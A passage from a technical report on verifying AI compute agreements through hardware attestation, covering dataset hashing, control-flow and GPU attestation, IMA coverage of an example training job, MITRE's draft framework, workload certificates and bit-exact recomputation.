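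Training data is hard to hash because jobs usually leave it on disk and read it in random order. If the dataset were hashed only once at the start, the operator could change it later, and a running hash of the records would depend on their order. *PAL*M* uses a *multiset hash*, which multiplies together a number for each record and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime. With the toy prime 17, three records whose numbers are 3, 5 and 7 have the product 105, which leaves 3 in any order. If the operator replaces the middle record with one whose number is 8, the product is 168, which leaves 15. The result also depends on how often the job reads each record, so two full passes over the original data give 3 × 3 = 9. The software adds each record's position to the record before computing its number, which stops the operator from supplying records in the wrong places.

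This protection slows light work considerably. Calculating simple statistics over BookCorpus, a collection of books, took 577 minutes with the multiset hash and 332 minutes without measurement. Training does much more arithmetic per record, so hashing adds proportionally less time. *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, Asokan's slides on the same work, gives an overhead of 5.66% for training and between 0.72% and 1.35% for fine-tuning when the data stays on disk. The training test used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A larger model does more arithmetic per token, so its overhead should be lower, although a job spread over many servers would need a way to combine its hashes.

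The main alternative that doesn't rely on trusted hardware is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves mathematically that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else about it. Asokan cites a proving time of about 15 minutes for each training step, so a job with 100,000 steps would need almost three years for its proofs.

The weak point of input and output binding is the name of the operation. In *PAL*M*, the measured software chooses a function from a known list and writes its name into the report. The verifier can trust the name because it can inspect that software. If the measured software were a general Python environment, the operator's script could train a model and write "inference" into the report, along with hashes of an invented prompt and answer. So the measured software still has to be a narrow program, but it can be a small one that starts the job, measures its inputs and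 outputs, and lets nothing else run in between.

### Records for each step

A single report at the end of a month-long run gives little evidence of what happened in the middle. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar criticism of systems that attest a training job only when it starts. It considers *federated learning*, in which several organisations train one model without sharing their data. A participant could pass the initial check and then, in a later round, skip a step such as removing personal information from its data.

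Their system makes a signed record for every step, with hashes of the step's input, code and output. An auditor can join the records into a graph, because the output of one step is the input of the next. Suppose a job turns weights W0 into W1, then W2, then W3, so the records contain (W0, W1), (W1, W2) and (W2, W3). If the operator leaves out the middle record, or secretly trains W2 a little more before the next step, the input of the last record won't match any recorded output. The auditor can also count the records to find out how many rounds there were.

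Guo and colleagues also wanted the records to remain trustworthy even if the operator can read all of the machine's memory, because attackers have repeatedly extracted secrets from encrypted virtual machines. They propose a protected environment, called an *exclave*, in which the software holds no secrets and only the hardware has the signing key. This suits an AI agreement because the operator owns the machine. The full design needs small changes to the processor makers' firmware, so the prototype used existing AMD processors and gave slightly weaker guarantees. The prototype reduced training speed by less than 12%.

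None of these systems records work that the operator chooses to leave out. If an operator fine-tunes one model in the measured environment and trains another outside it, the records of the fine-tuning will be accurate but will omit the training. To find the omission, the verifier would have to compare the recorded work with everything the cluster's chips could have done. Recomputation and physical signals are more useful for this than hashes.

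### Attesting the path of execution

Anyone relying on input and output records assumes that the approved program ran as written. *Control-flow attestation* checks that assumption by recording the path the processor took through the program. Abera and colleagues introduced it in 2016 for small embedded devices.

The verifier first divides the program into *basic blocks*, which are runs of instructions with no jumps except at the end, and lists every permitted move from one block to another. The result is a *control-flow graph*. A small serving program might have five blocks:

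- A reads the prompt.
- B checks whether the prompt is empty.
- C returns an error.
- D runs the model.
- E returns the answer.

The permitted moves are A to B, B to C, B to D, and D to E. While the program runs, a measuring tool records the blocks and sends the list to the verifier. The path A, B, D, E passes, but A, B, D, C fails because the graph has no move from D to C.

Checking the computation catches attacks that change no code. When a program calls a function, it stores the address to return to afterwards. If a bug lets an over-long input overwrite that address, the attacker can make the program continue somewhere else, using only instructions already in memory. The hashes of the file and of the code in memory stay the same.

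How well the result distinguishes types of work depends on the program, as it does with a hash. A training framework is permitted to move from calculating the error to updating the weights, so a run that trains passes the check just like one that doesn't. The interpreter is a worse case because any script follows a permitted path: the interpreter's compiled code reads a bytecode instruction, jumps to the block that carries it out and returns for the next one. The recorded path would be more useful to the verifier than the pass or fail result, since it shows how many times the program reached the block that updates the weights. Some systems send only a hash of the path to save bandwidth, which would lose this count.

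### SAGE: checking a GPU by its speed

A GPU runs the arithmetic, and older GPUs have no hardware for attesting anything. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023), in *SAGE*, found a way to check the code on an NVIDIA A100 with software alone. The verifier here is a small program on the same server, inside an Intel SGX enclave, which is a protected area of the processor. The check goes as follows:

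1. The enclave places a checking function on the GPU and sends it random numbers.
2. The function computes a checksum over half a megabyte of GPU memory that includes its own code. It reads that memory in an unpredictable order which depends on the random numbers.
3. The enclave times the function and compares the checksum with one that it calculates itself.
4. If the value is right and arrived in time, the enclave and the GPU agree on a secret key. From then on, the GPU accepts only commands and code that carry the key.

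The timing matters because an attacker who has changed the function can still produce the right checksum by keeping a clean copy and redirecting every read to it, but the redirections take extra time. The function has to use the GPU fully, or the attacker could do the extra work on idle capacity without slowing the checksum. On the A100 it runs 221,184 threads at once, and Ivanov and colleagues wrote its machine code by hand because NVIDIA's compiler produced a much slower version.

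One test added a single no-op instruction to the function's loop. The unmodified function took 0.4941 seconds on average. The detection threshold was 0.4964 seconds, which about one unmodified run in 200 would exceed by chance. With the extra instruction, even the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, so the attack was detectable, but by a margin of only 0.2 milliseconds.

That version of the function left out a defence in the design. The function is meant to rewrite some of its own instructions as it runs, to stop an attacker from running a changed copy while checksumming the original. This forces the GPU to keep reloading instructions, which reduced its use to 75% of peak and gave an attacker spare capacity to hide work. Another version restored full use, but the enclave's side of the check then took about 8 minutes on one processor and 39 minutes on another. No tested version combined the full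 defence, full use of the GPU and a practical checking time. Ivanov and colleagues think NVIDIA could fix this with an instruction that clears the GPU's store of recent instructions.

In a matrix multiplication test in an earlier version of the paper, *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), the GPU kernel ran at its normal speed after the check, but the check took about 3.5 times as long as multiplying two large matrices. In that version, the server had to repeat the check for each new GPU kernel, so a training step that launches 2,000 kernels would spend more than 16 minutes on checks. The 2023 design appears to avoid this by leaving a small program on the GPU that accepts further code under the same key.

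For an AI agreement, the hardware assumption is the bigger obstacle. The enclave has to know the exact GPU model and its clock speed, because a faster GPU could do the extra work in time. The 2023 paper assumes an attacker who can remotely change any software on the server but not the hardware, and suggests that a user or a trusted cloud provider manages the machine. But an operator could raise the clock speed or quietly install a faster GPU, so a verifier would have to inspect and seal the server before trusting the timing.

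SAGE shows that the right GPU kernel started on a clean GPU, but it doesn't record which path the kernel took or whether the CPU program should have launched it.

### WarpGuard: tracing the CPU and GPU together

Lindenmeier and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, published a system in July 2026 that attests the CPU and GPU together. They argue that checking each one separately isn't enough, because an attacker might leave every program intact and make the CPU launch a different approved GPU kernel, or launch the right one with the wrong number of threads. In their example, an attacker replaces a robot's obstacle detector with another legitimate model that usually reports no obstacle.

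WarpGuard traces the basic blocks of both the CPU program and the GPU kernel. It also records each kernel launch, with a counter, a hash of the kernel, the number of threads and the place in the CPU program that made the launch. The verifier holds a combined control-flow graph and a policy that lists which kernels each place in the CPU program may launch, and with how many threads.

Tracing thousands of threads separately would overwhelm the GPU's memory. NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called *warps*, which normally execute the same instruction at the same time. WarpGuard therefore writes one 16-byte record for the whole warp, which reduces the trace data by up to 32 times. If the threads in a warp take different branches, the GPU runs the branches in turn, and WarpGuard writes a record for each.

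The launch records would be the most useful part for a verifier. Their counter shows how often each GPU kernel ran, which a log of load calls can't show. A policy could permit a serving program to run only the GPU kernels it needs, and only in the places where it needs them.

The prototype ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots with 8 GB of memory. Its costs are high:

| Test | Slowdown when tracing every block | Slowdown when tracing only function starts |
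|---|---|---|
| SPECaccel, a set of scientific programs | 39.3 times on average | 26.7 times on average |
| Eight image models, used for inference | 15.5 to 120 times | 1.9 to 6.9 times |

Lindenmeier and colleagues call the overhead moderate, which may be true for a robot that needs only a few dozen images a second. But a 30-day training job would take 57 to 207 days if it slowed as much as the image models did. Most of the overhead comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the tracing code while the program runs, not from the tracing itself. Processor makers offer hardware tracing for CPUs with an overhead below 5%, but no public equivalent exists for NVIDIA's GPUs. Recording only the launches should slow a job much less than tracing blocks, though the tests didn't measure that separately.

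WarpGuard reports a test of only one attack, a published one in which an over-long input overwrites a return address on the GPU and sends the GPU kernel into a function that adds 10 instead of 1. The function was part of the approved GPU kernel, so its blocks looked legitimate, but the verifier caught the attack because the move into the function wasn't in the graph. The paper explains why the system should also raise an alarm for altered GPU kernels, swapped GPU kernels and wrong thread counts, but reports no tests of these. The prototype collects the CPU trace without checking it, and a person has to compare the launch records with the policy.

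WarpGuard would also need changes to work against a hostile operator. It trusts the operating system, the GPU driver and the program that collects the traces, all of which the operator controls. It identifies GPU kernels with FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit hash that doesn't stop someone from deliberately constructing two GPU kernels with the same value. The researchers describe the prototype's hash as covering each instruction's position and type, in which case changing a constant might leave the hash unchanged, but elsewhere they say it covers every byte. Replacing it with SHA-256 over the whole GPU kernel would be easy. The trace is harder to protect, because it sits in GPU memory that the traced GPU kernel can also write to until the server copies it out.

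WarpGuard also doesn't yet cover GPU kernels compiled while the job runs. Lindenmeier and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and name PyTorch as a framework that can produce such kernels. The verifier builds its graphs before the job starts, from GPU kernels that already exist in files. In the example job, it would have no graph for the kernel that torch.compile generates for `step` or for the custom Triton kernel.

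For a settled job, the parties could freeze the cache after a supervised run and build the missing graphs from the cubins in it. Any GPU kernel that the run hadn't produced would still have no graph.

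## How much of one training job the measurements cover

*Coverage* is the share of a job that a measurement identifies, and a coverage percentage means little without a unit. An operator could count the files the job loaded, the GPU time it spent in identified code, or the facts that determine the finished model. The resulting percentages differ greatly for the example training job. In each case, a part counts as identified only if the verifier can match its hash to a reference value.

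### Three units

Coverage is easiest to count in files, because an IMA log has a line for each file it measured. Suppose the example job loads 5,000 files: 400 programs and compiled libraries, 3,600 Python and configuration files, and 1,000 files of training data. A policy that measures only the code that processes start or map as executable records 400 of them, or 8%, including the libraries whose ready-made GPU kernels may do most of the arithmetic. It misses `train.py` and `run.yaml`, which are only two of the 5,000 files but determine whether the job trains a model at all.

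The file count also depends on how the operator packs the data into files. If the training data were stored as 1.28 million separate images, a log that listed every image but none of the 4,000 program files would still cover 99.7% of the files.

GPU time weights each GPU kernel by how long it runs. This unit is more relevant to an AI agreement, since limits on training are often limits on computation. But it gives no weight to Python code, which runs on the CPU and controls what the GPU does.

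The last unit is the set of facts that determine the result:

W_n = F(P, c, D, W_0, n)

Here W_n is the finished model, P the code, c the configuration, D the data, W_0 the starting weights and n the number of steps. Coverage in this unit is a list of the inputs that the evidence establishes, rather than a percentage. A different dataset would have produced a different model, so a verifier who knows every input except the dataset isn't 80% of the way to knowing the model. Even the full list doesn't determine the weights exactly, because repeated runs on GPUs can differ slightly.

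### What the built-in IMA policy records

According to *IMA Policy* in the IMA documentation, a server has no measurement rules unless somebody selects a policy, even though the Linux kernel documentation gives a "default policy" for IMA. The usual choice is the built-in policy `tcb`, which the operator turns on in the kernel's start-up options. It measures programs that start, files that processes map as executable, modules and firmware that the kernel loads, and every file that the administrator account, root, opens for reading. Unlike the example policy in Keylime's documentation, `tcb` doesn't exclude overlayfs, so it covers files in containers, but it does exclude tmpfs.

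Because of the rule about root, the log depends on which account runs the job. Programs in a container commonly run as root unless the image's author chooses another account. If the example job runs as root, the log has lines for `train.py`, every module it imports, `run.yaml` and the dataset's files, as well as the 400 compiled files. If the author adds one line to the image's recipe that switches to an ordinary account, the log has lines for only the compiled files.

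An honest operator may switch to an ordinary account because it is standard security advice and avoids having IMA hash the whole dataset. The missing lines are therefore not a sign of cheating. A verifier who wants them should ask for a rule that measures the files the job's account reads from the file system that holds the code.

The operator can also replace the built-in policy while the server runs. The `tcb` policy includes a rule that measures a new policy file, so the replacement should add an entry to the log. But the IMA documentation describes a way to load a policy line by line, which gives the Linux kernel no file to measure. That method fails if the server accepts only signed policies, so a verifier would want the server to require signatures.

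### The example job, layer by layer

The table compares four sets of evidence, all of which include the boot-time measurements. "IMA" adds the `tcb` policy. "Container policy" instead adds a Parma-style policy, which limits what can start in an encrypted virtual machine. "Compiler inputs" includes the container policy and adds a record of everything that went into compiling the GPU kernels. "If" marks a condition under which the verifier could identify the part.

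| Part of the job | Boot only | IMA | Container policy | Compiler inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainboard firmware, Linux kernel and its options | Identified | Identified | Identified | Identified |
| GPU firmware | If the GPU signs a report | If the GPU signs a report | If the GPU signs a report | If the GPU signs a report |
| GPU driver | No | Identified | If it is in the measured virtual machine | If it is in the measured virtual machine |
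| Container runtime, Python interpreter, compiled libraries | No | Identified | Identified | Identified |
| Python text and `run.yaml` | No | If the job runs as root | Identified | Identified |
| Command line and environment variables | No | No | If the policy lists exact values | If the policy lists exact values |
| Dataset | No | If the job runs as root | If the policy includes its root hash | If the policy includes its root hash |
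| Ready-made GPU kernels | No | If the libraries contain cubins for this GPU | If the libraries contain cubins for this GPU | If the libraries contain cubins for this GPU |
| GPU kernels from torch.compile and Triton | No | No | If the image contains them | If compilation is deterministic |
| Number of steps that ran | No | No | No | No |
| Finished checkpoint | No | No | No | No |

The first column is nearly empty even on recent hardware. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a server in confidential mode encrypts the links between its GPUs, and each GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain is verified. This protects the data on its way to the GPUs but doesn't identify any part of the job.

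If a job runs as root, IMA gives the verifier hashes of the dataset's files but not the command line. A container policy gives the verifier the command line, but it covers the dataset's contents only if it includes a root hash for them. An operator could use both inside the same virtual machine.

`run.yaml` contains the planned number of steps, but the job may crash early, resume from a checkpoint or run twice. None of the four sets of evidence includes a count of the steps that actually ran.

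### The GPU-time sum

To work out coverage by GPU time, the verifier adds up the time that the job spends in identified GPU kernels and divides by the total:

coverage = Σ tᵢkᵢ / Σ tᵢ

Here tᵢ is the time spent in GPU kernel i, and kᵢ is 1 if the verifier can identify that kernel and 0 if not. The figures below are illustrative and describe one training step of 1,000 milliseconds.

| Where the GPU kernels come from | Time per step | Identified by file measurement | Identified with compiler inputs |
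|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries, shipped in measured files | 620 ms | 620 ms | 620 ms |
| TorchInductor, the code generator in torch.compile | 290 ms | 0 ms | 290 ms |
| The custom Triton function | 90 ms | 0 ms | 90 ms |
| Total | 1,000 ms | 620 ms (62%) | 1,000 ms (100%) |

The rise in coverage from 62% to 100% depends on the condition K = C(G, S, E), under which the verifier can recalculate each GPU kernel. It also assumes that the job loads the compiler's output rather than a substitute from a cache. Coverage is 91% if the parties can recalculate only the TorchInductor kernels, and 71% if they can identify only the custom kernel, for instance from a signed file.

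Hashes don't include durations, so the verifier needs another source for kernel run times. It could run the approved job for a few hundred steps on the same type of GPU with synthetic data and time each GPU kernel. Using the operator's own timings takes less work, but the operator could understate the run times of unidentified kernels.

Even high coverage can leave a lot of computation unidentified. A job that uses 1,000 GPUs for 30 days takes 720,000 GPU-hours. Coverage of 62% leaves 273,600 of those hours unidentified, and 99% leaves 7,200. The fine-tuning job in the earlier Axolotl comparison, which takes 4.8 × 10^17 operations, would run for about 20 minutes on one GPU that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so an operator could in principle hide many such jobs in the last 1%. But the scripts would have to launch those jobs, so a reviewer who reads the scripts has a fair chance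 of finding them.

A minimum coverage percentage in an agreement would also push operators towards slower code. If the engineers switched off torch.compile, ready-made GPU kernels from the libraries would do the work of the TorchInductor kernels. If that work then took 500 ms instead of 290 ms, the step would take 1,210 ms, and file measurement would identify 1,120 ms of it. Coverage would rise to 93%, but the job would take 21% longer.

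Evidence about the CPU doesn't count towards coverage measured by GPU time. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that produces evidence that a machine correctly carried out an operation on a model. The current version supports inference that runs entirely on the CPU. Its monitor can't observe what a GPU writes to memory, and its rules would have to be extended to cover the GPU. EVOLVE would therefore cover none of the example job's GPU time.

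### The units side by side

The next table applies all three units to the example job. It assumes the verifier has a reference value for every file, including those in the dataset, and that `run.yaml` contains a seed from which the script creates the starting weights. The container policy lists the exact command line and environment variables, and the job reads the dataset through an ordinary mount.

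| Evidence | Files | GPU time | Facts fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot only | 0% | 0% | None |
| IMA, job runs under an ordinary account | 8% | 62% | None |
| IMA, job runs as root | 100% | 62% | Contents of the dataset |
| Container policy | 80% | 62% | Configuration, starting weights |
| Container policy and compiler inputs | 80% | 100% | Code, configuration, starting weights |

An operator could truthfully report 100% coverage with either of two quite different sets of evidence. With IMA and a job that runs as root, the verifier can identify every file but not the GPU kernels that take 38% of the time. With compiler inputs, it can identify every GPU kernel but not the dataset. Neither set shows how many steps the job ran, because a 30-day run and a 3-day run can load exactly the same files and GPU kernels. At one second per step, the 30-day run has about 2.6 million steps and the 3-day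 run has about 259,000.

A verifier who needs the dataset and the step count has to get them from records made during the run. The multiset hash in *PAL*M* partly meets this need. If one full pass over the data gives the value h, then k passes give h^k, so a verifier who has h can find k by trying successive values, without seeing the data. With the toy prime 17 and a one-pass value of 3, a final value of 10 means three passes, because 3^3 is 27, which leaves 10 when divided by 17. This works only for whole passes, so if a run stops partway through one, the verifier needs a list of the records it read.

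Hashing the records would take little compute, even for a very large run. *PAL*M* took about 2.4 milliseconds per record, regardless of what the job then did with it. At 1,024 tokens per record, a run on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9,800 hours of processor-core time, which 125 servers with 100 cores each could finish in less than an hour. Combining the results is also simple, because the verifier can multiply the servers' values together. The harder problem is a server that has been tampered with and reports a false value. *PAL*M* leaves proofs for training on many servers to future work, so the dataset row of the tally can't yet be counted as solved for a large job.

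### A job whose code is predictable

A job is *closed* if the verifier can work out, before the job starts, every piece of code that it might load:

L = f(I, A, H)

L is the list of code, I the container image, A the command line and environment variables, and H the hardware with its driver. A closed job may still generate code as it runs, provided that the result follows from I, A and H. Four conditions are needed:

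- **Read-only image.** The launch policy identifies the image by hash, and the server checks each block as it reads it. The job uses its writable space only for data.
- **No fetched packages.** Everything that `pip install` would have downloaded at the start is already in the image.
- **No program text from outside the image.** This rules out shells, notebooks, unlisted uses of `python -c`, checkpoints in the pickle format, and scripts that call `exec` on downloaded text.
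- **Predictable GPU kernels.** The operator compiles them in advance, or records enough for the verifier to recalculate them. Autotuning is off, or the operator keeps the timings.

The example job fails the last condition in one small way, because torch.compile generates an extra GPU kernel for the final batch of three sequences. The code therefore depends on the size of the dataset, which isn't in the formula. The engineers could set PyTorch's data loader to drop an incomplete last batch, which would leave three sequences in a million unused.

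The launch policy can enforce the read-only image and the exact command, but somebody still has to read the scripts. An easy extra test is to run the job twice with different invented data of the same size and compare the hashes of everything it loaded. If the hashes differ, the code depends on the data. Matching hashes are weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a script could load something new only on a certain date or after reading a certain record.

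*EnclaveX* (2026) shows how an operator or customer could enforce such conditions with encryption keys. A module in the Linux kernel hashes the machine-learning application, for training as well as inference, and sends a signed report to a separate service. The service compares the report with a policy and releases the keys to decrypt the data only if the report matches. This protects a data owner who doesn't trust the machine, but an operator who already has the training data in readable form doesn't need the keys.

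### Who can afford a closed job

A stable inference service can meet these conditions fairly easily, and some providers have a commercial reason to try. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a language-model service that keeps users' data inside encrypted virtual machines unless it first logs what it will disclose and to whom. Before sending a prompt, the user's client checks that the service's software matches one expected measurement. A separate logging service releases the keys to saved conversations only to machines with that measurement.

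This works because the software changes rarely enough for somebody to review each version. Shiina and colleagues expect users to review the code themselves or rely on a trusted auditor's review. They also assume that the inference server, such as vLLM, handles each request separately and doesn't communicate with the outside. A match with the expected measurement shows which software is running, but vLLM is large, and they still have to assume that it behaves this way.

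Research code is much harder to finalize in advance. Suppose 200 researchers each launch five jobs a day, every one with edited code. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per edit, the 1,000 launches take 167 hours of review a day, or about 21 full-time reviewers. The researchers would also have to wait for a new image and new GPU kernels before each launch, though they often only want to test a changed line. Research code changes often, and the IMA documentation advises against measuring such files, partly because nobody has approved hashes for them.

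Review after the fact is more practical. The operator would record the hash of each version, keep the files and let reviewers pick 5% of the launches at random, which would take about one reviewer. If a forbidden project needed 60 launches, the chance that at least one would be reviewed is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. A single forbidden launch would go unreviewed 19 times out of 20, so this method is better at catching projects that take many attempts. It also requires every launch to be recorded.

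The largest training runs probably resemble the inference service more than the research cluster. A run that occupies thousands of GPUs for a month normally has a settled design. It may restart many times after hardware faults, but mostly from the same image, and its engineers might change the code only a few times. An agreement could therefore require closed jobs above a certain size and accept sampling below it. That threshold is hard to set because many small jobs can together use a lot of compute.

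### MITRE's draft framework

The most detailed attempt to standardise such evidence for AI is *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft by a working group that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, convened with the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary. Spina, Warner and colleagues argue that a check at boot isn't enough, and that servers should collect new evidence throughout a job, every 60 seconds by default. They sort the evidence by whether it covers the platform, the software image or run-time behaviour. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, the page that introduces the draft, asked for comments by 31 August 2026, so the final version may differ.

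The summary at the front promises controls for both inference and training, but most of the seven AI controls fit only inference.

| Control in the draft | What it checks | Use for the example training job |
|---|---|---|
| Model weight integrity | Whether encrypted weights decrypt without a sign of alteration | Fixes the starting weights if the job loads them from a file |
| Model provenance | A signature over the weights, tokenizer and model configuration | Fixes the same weights and the tokenizer |
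| Registration of data sources | A signed list of the databases and documents that a model may consult when answering | None as written, but a similar list could cover training data |
| Guardrail configuration | A hash of the system prompts and filter rules | None as written, but the same method would cover `run.yaml` |
| Behaviour profile | System calls and network connections, against an expected pattern | May reveal an unexpected program |
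| Run-time check of data sources | Whether connections go only to listed sources | May reveal data from elsewhere |
| Drift detection | Changes in a model's outputs, reported by an outside tool | None |

None of the controls covers the training dataset, the number of steps or the GPU kernels that a job generates. The draft leaves training across many servers and standard evidence about GPU behaviour to future work. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that IMA may miss Python code that a job loads or generates while it runs, and they recommend also monitoring the behaviour of such jobs. That would help against an intruder who starts a strange program, but less against an operator who replaces one training job with another, because the two jobs may make much the same system calls.

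The draft's method for checking model weights is sensible but needs care in an agreement. Weight files can exceed 100 GB, so the draft avoids hashing them at boot and relies on *authenticated encryption*, which detects any change when the server decrypts the file. This shows that the file is the one the key holder encrypted, but an operator who holds the key can encrypt any weights. The verifier would therefore also need a digest of the weights, which the draft recommends recording.

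The example job would probably fail the draft's run-time checks almost immediately. The launcher that Triton builds for the custom GPU kernel would appear in IMA's log as a new file with no reference value, which the draft treats as possible unauthorised code. This would trigger an alert or a failure, depending on the operator's settings. The GPU kernel itself would trigger neither. The draft recommends a full redeployment after a failure, but the new machine would build the same launcher and fail again.

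Two ideas in the draft would work well in an agreement. The draft lets customers set some reference values but not override those set by the platform vendor. In an agreement, the verifier could take the vendor's place, so an operator could add its own programs but not approve a different Linux kernel. The draft also requires each system to publish how it gathers evidence from the running Linux kernel and what that method can't cover. But it doesn't specify a unit for coverage, so if 8% of an operator's files and 62% of its GPU time were identified, the operator could choose which figure to publish.

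## What code measurement can add to verifying an AI agreement

The coverage figures for the example job are of little use to a verifier who doesn't trust the server that produced the hashes. Published proposals for checking AI agreements differ on how to handle this. Some would make the AI chips trustworthy enough to report what they run. Others assume that rival states will never trust each other's chips, and would collect evidence from the cables instead. Under both approaches, the verifier needs to know which code the operator ran, though for different reasons.

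### Certificates from the machine itself

Baker and colleagues propose *workload certificates*, in which the chips sign a statement of how they produced a result. For the example job, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The operator loads the job with a declaration in a fixed format. It states whether the job is training or inference, and where in memory or on the network the weights and data will be.
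2. The *system software*, meaning the firmware and the operating system, checks the declaration against the code and data it can observe.
3. The system software tests whether the model, data and code follow the agreement's rules, or signs a record that the verifier can test later.
4. The chip keeps a count of its certificates that the operator can't lower. The verifier asks for the count with a fresh nonce and compares it with the certificates it has received.

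Baker and colleagues treat whatever code the operator loads onto the server's processors as an implicit declaration, so the operator makes no separate one. This is sensible because the program is a better account of a job than any description of it. But in the example job, the declaration would omit much of the arithmetic unless it also covered the GPU kernels that torch.compile and Triton generate after launch. A closed job, whose code the verifier can list in advance, would fit the scheme best.

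Step 2 is the hardest. The system software can't treat the file leaving the cluster at the end as the trained model, because an operator could hide the real weights in a harmless-looking output. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how data moves inside the cluster. For example, chips that train a model together repeatedly combine their updates to the weights, while chips serving a model don't. Nobody has solved this step for an operator who deliberately obscures the code. Control-flow attestation would also record the path the program took, but the verifier would still have to work out which data was the model.

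The scheme also assumes secure boot on both the AI chips and the server's processors, and tampering with secure boot must at least leave traces. Each chip needs a private key that the operator can't read or replace. The chip's maker normally approves the system software, although Baker and colleagues think a verifier might take over that role. The chips would have to check each other's certificates, because an operator could mix approved chips with others that log nothing.

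A limited version of workload certificates exists as open-source software, but Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips will withstand a determined state, partly because leading chips have no separate security module. Some flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Still, Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing features might turn out to be secure enough.

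Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 proposed mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that production systems or working prototypes exist, and "near-term" that engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" that it is only a concept. Five of the ratings bear on the evidence discussed here:

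| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Protected environments on AI chips that attest a workload | Requires R&D |
| Proof that a particular training run produced a model | Requires R&D |
| Remote attestation tied to a licence that the chip must renew | Near-term on commercial hardware, requires R&D against a hostile state |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for coarse detection, near-term for identifying AI work |
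| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |

The ratings are Ansari's own reading of the literature, taking the more conservative view where sources disagreed. One objection to attesting workloads was that confidential mode on NVIDIA's GPUs covered only one GPU at a time. NVIDIA's Blackwell servers have since weakened that objection by protecting the links between GPUs in one server. A training run across thousands of GPUs is still a much larger problem.

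Ansari argues that an agreement should aim to detect tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, instead of relying on tamper-proof hardware. By that standard, a signed list of hashes is useful when inspectors can visit the servers and examine a random sample of them, but much weaker if the verifier cannot enter the building.

### Evidence from the cables

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that the operator and the verifier are rival states and that neither will accept a complex chip from the other. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

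The design therefore relies on parts that both sides can inspect, such as optical splitters, in which two glass fibres touch and some of the light in one passes into the other. Network taps hash all traffic that enters or leaves a group of servers. As in the earlier design by Cankaya and colleagues, the verifier gets only the hashes and later asks for the data behind a random sample of them.

The operator puts this data in a sealed room in its building and never hands it directly to the verifier. The room holds at least three small clusters. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. Each cluster repeats the declared computation and compares the result with the recorded traffic, and a verdict leaves the room only when all the clusters agree.

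Even the GPUs in that room don't have to be trustworthy. A small, simple device gives them the inputs but withholds the result the operator claimed, so a GPU with a hidden flaw can't just return that result.

Cankaya aims for the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors and to be ready within months, but nobody has yet built all the parts. One missing part is a tamper-resistant filter, hardwired into a simple chip, that would remove hidden messages from network traffic. The design also suits serving better than training. A serving group can consist of a few hundred chips, and taps around it capture prompts and answers. For a training job, the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or read its internal links, which carry far more data.

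Baker and colleagues describe a more ambitious tap that would record the GPU kernels as they travel to the chips. The verifier would then have to connect these kernels to the declared Python code. It could compile the declared code and compare the output with the recorded kernels, or try to reconstruct the code from the kernels. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem, but the first method tests the condition K = C(G, S, E) from the discussion of generated GPU kernels. It would be much easier if the operator recorded its compiler inputs.

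### Why recomputation needs the exact software

Cankaya's sealed room does not use a TPM quote, but it does need the operator's software, because two correct programs can give different answers to the same calculation.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 at each step. Adding the small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding 100 then gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs round similarly when they add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions depends on the GPU kernel and the hardware.

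The resulting differences, which engineers often describe as random, did not appear in Cankaya's (2026) tests when the type of GPU, the software versions, the number format, the GPU kernels and the way the model was split across GPUs stayed the same. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, repeated runs of language models under these conditions matched to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type. The tests used the unmodified serving program vLLM and another common library. Major updates to NVIDIA's mathematical libraries changed the model's intermediate values by 1% to 5%.

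The only true randomness came from certain GPU kernels for compressed models, in which many threads add to the same number in whatever order they arrive. Switching to another kernel for the same model removed the randomness.

Batch size mattered too, because a GPU kernel may divide the work differently for 8 requests than for 16. The operator would have to record the batch size, a single whole number, each time the model runs. The tests covered inference, so they don't show that a month of training would repeat bit for bit.

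For the example job, most of what recomputation needs is the same information that measurement would record:

| Needed for an exact repeat | Where the operator can record it |
|---|---|
| Type of GPU | Hardware declaration |
| Versions of PyTorch and NVIDIA's libraries | Image digest |
| Ready-made GPU kernels | Image digest |
| Generated GPU kernels | Compiler inputs, with any autotuning results |
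| Starting weights, in their exact number format | Hash of the checkpoint, or the seed |
| How the job divides the model among GPUs | Launch command and `run.yaml` |
| Batch size at each step | A log that the job writes |

The generated GPU kernels matter because torch.compile can change the rounding. A kernel that multiplies and adds in a single instruction rounds once, whereas separate kernels for the two operations round twice. Autotuning can also change the rounding, because it chooses among candidate kernels that may split a long sum in different places. The operator's record of which kernel was chosen is therefore part of the information needed to reproduce the result exactly.

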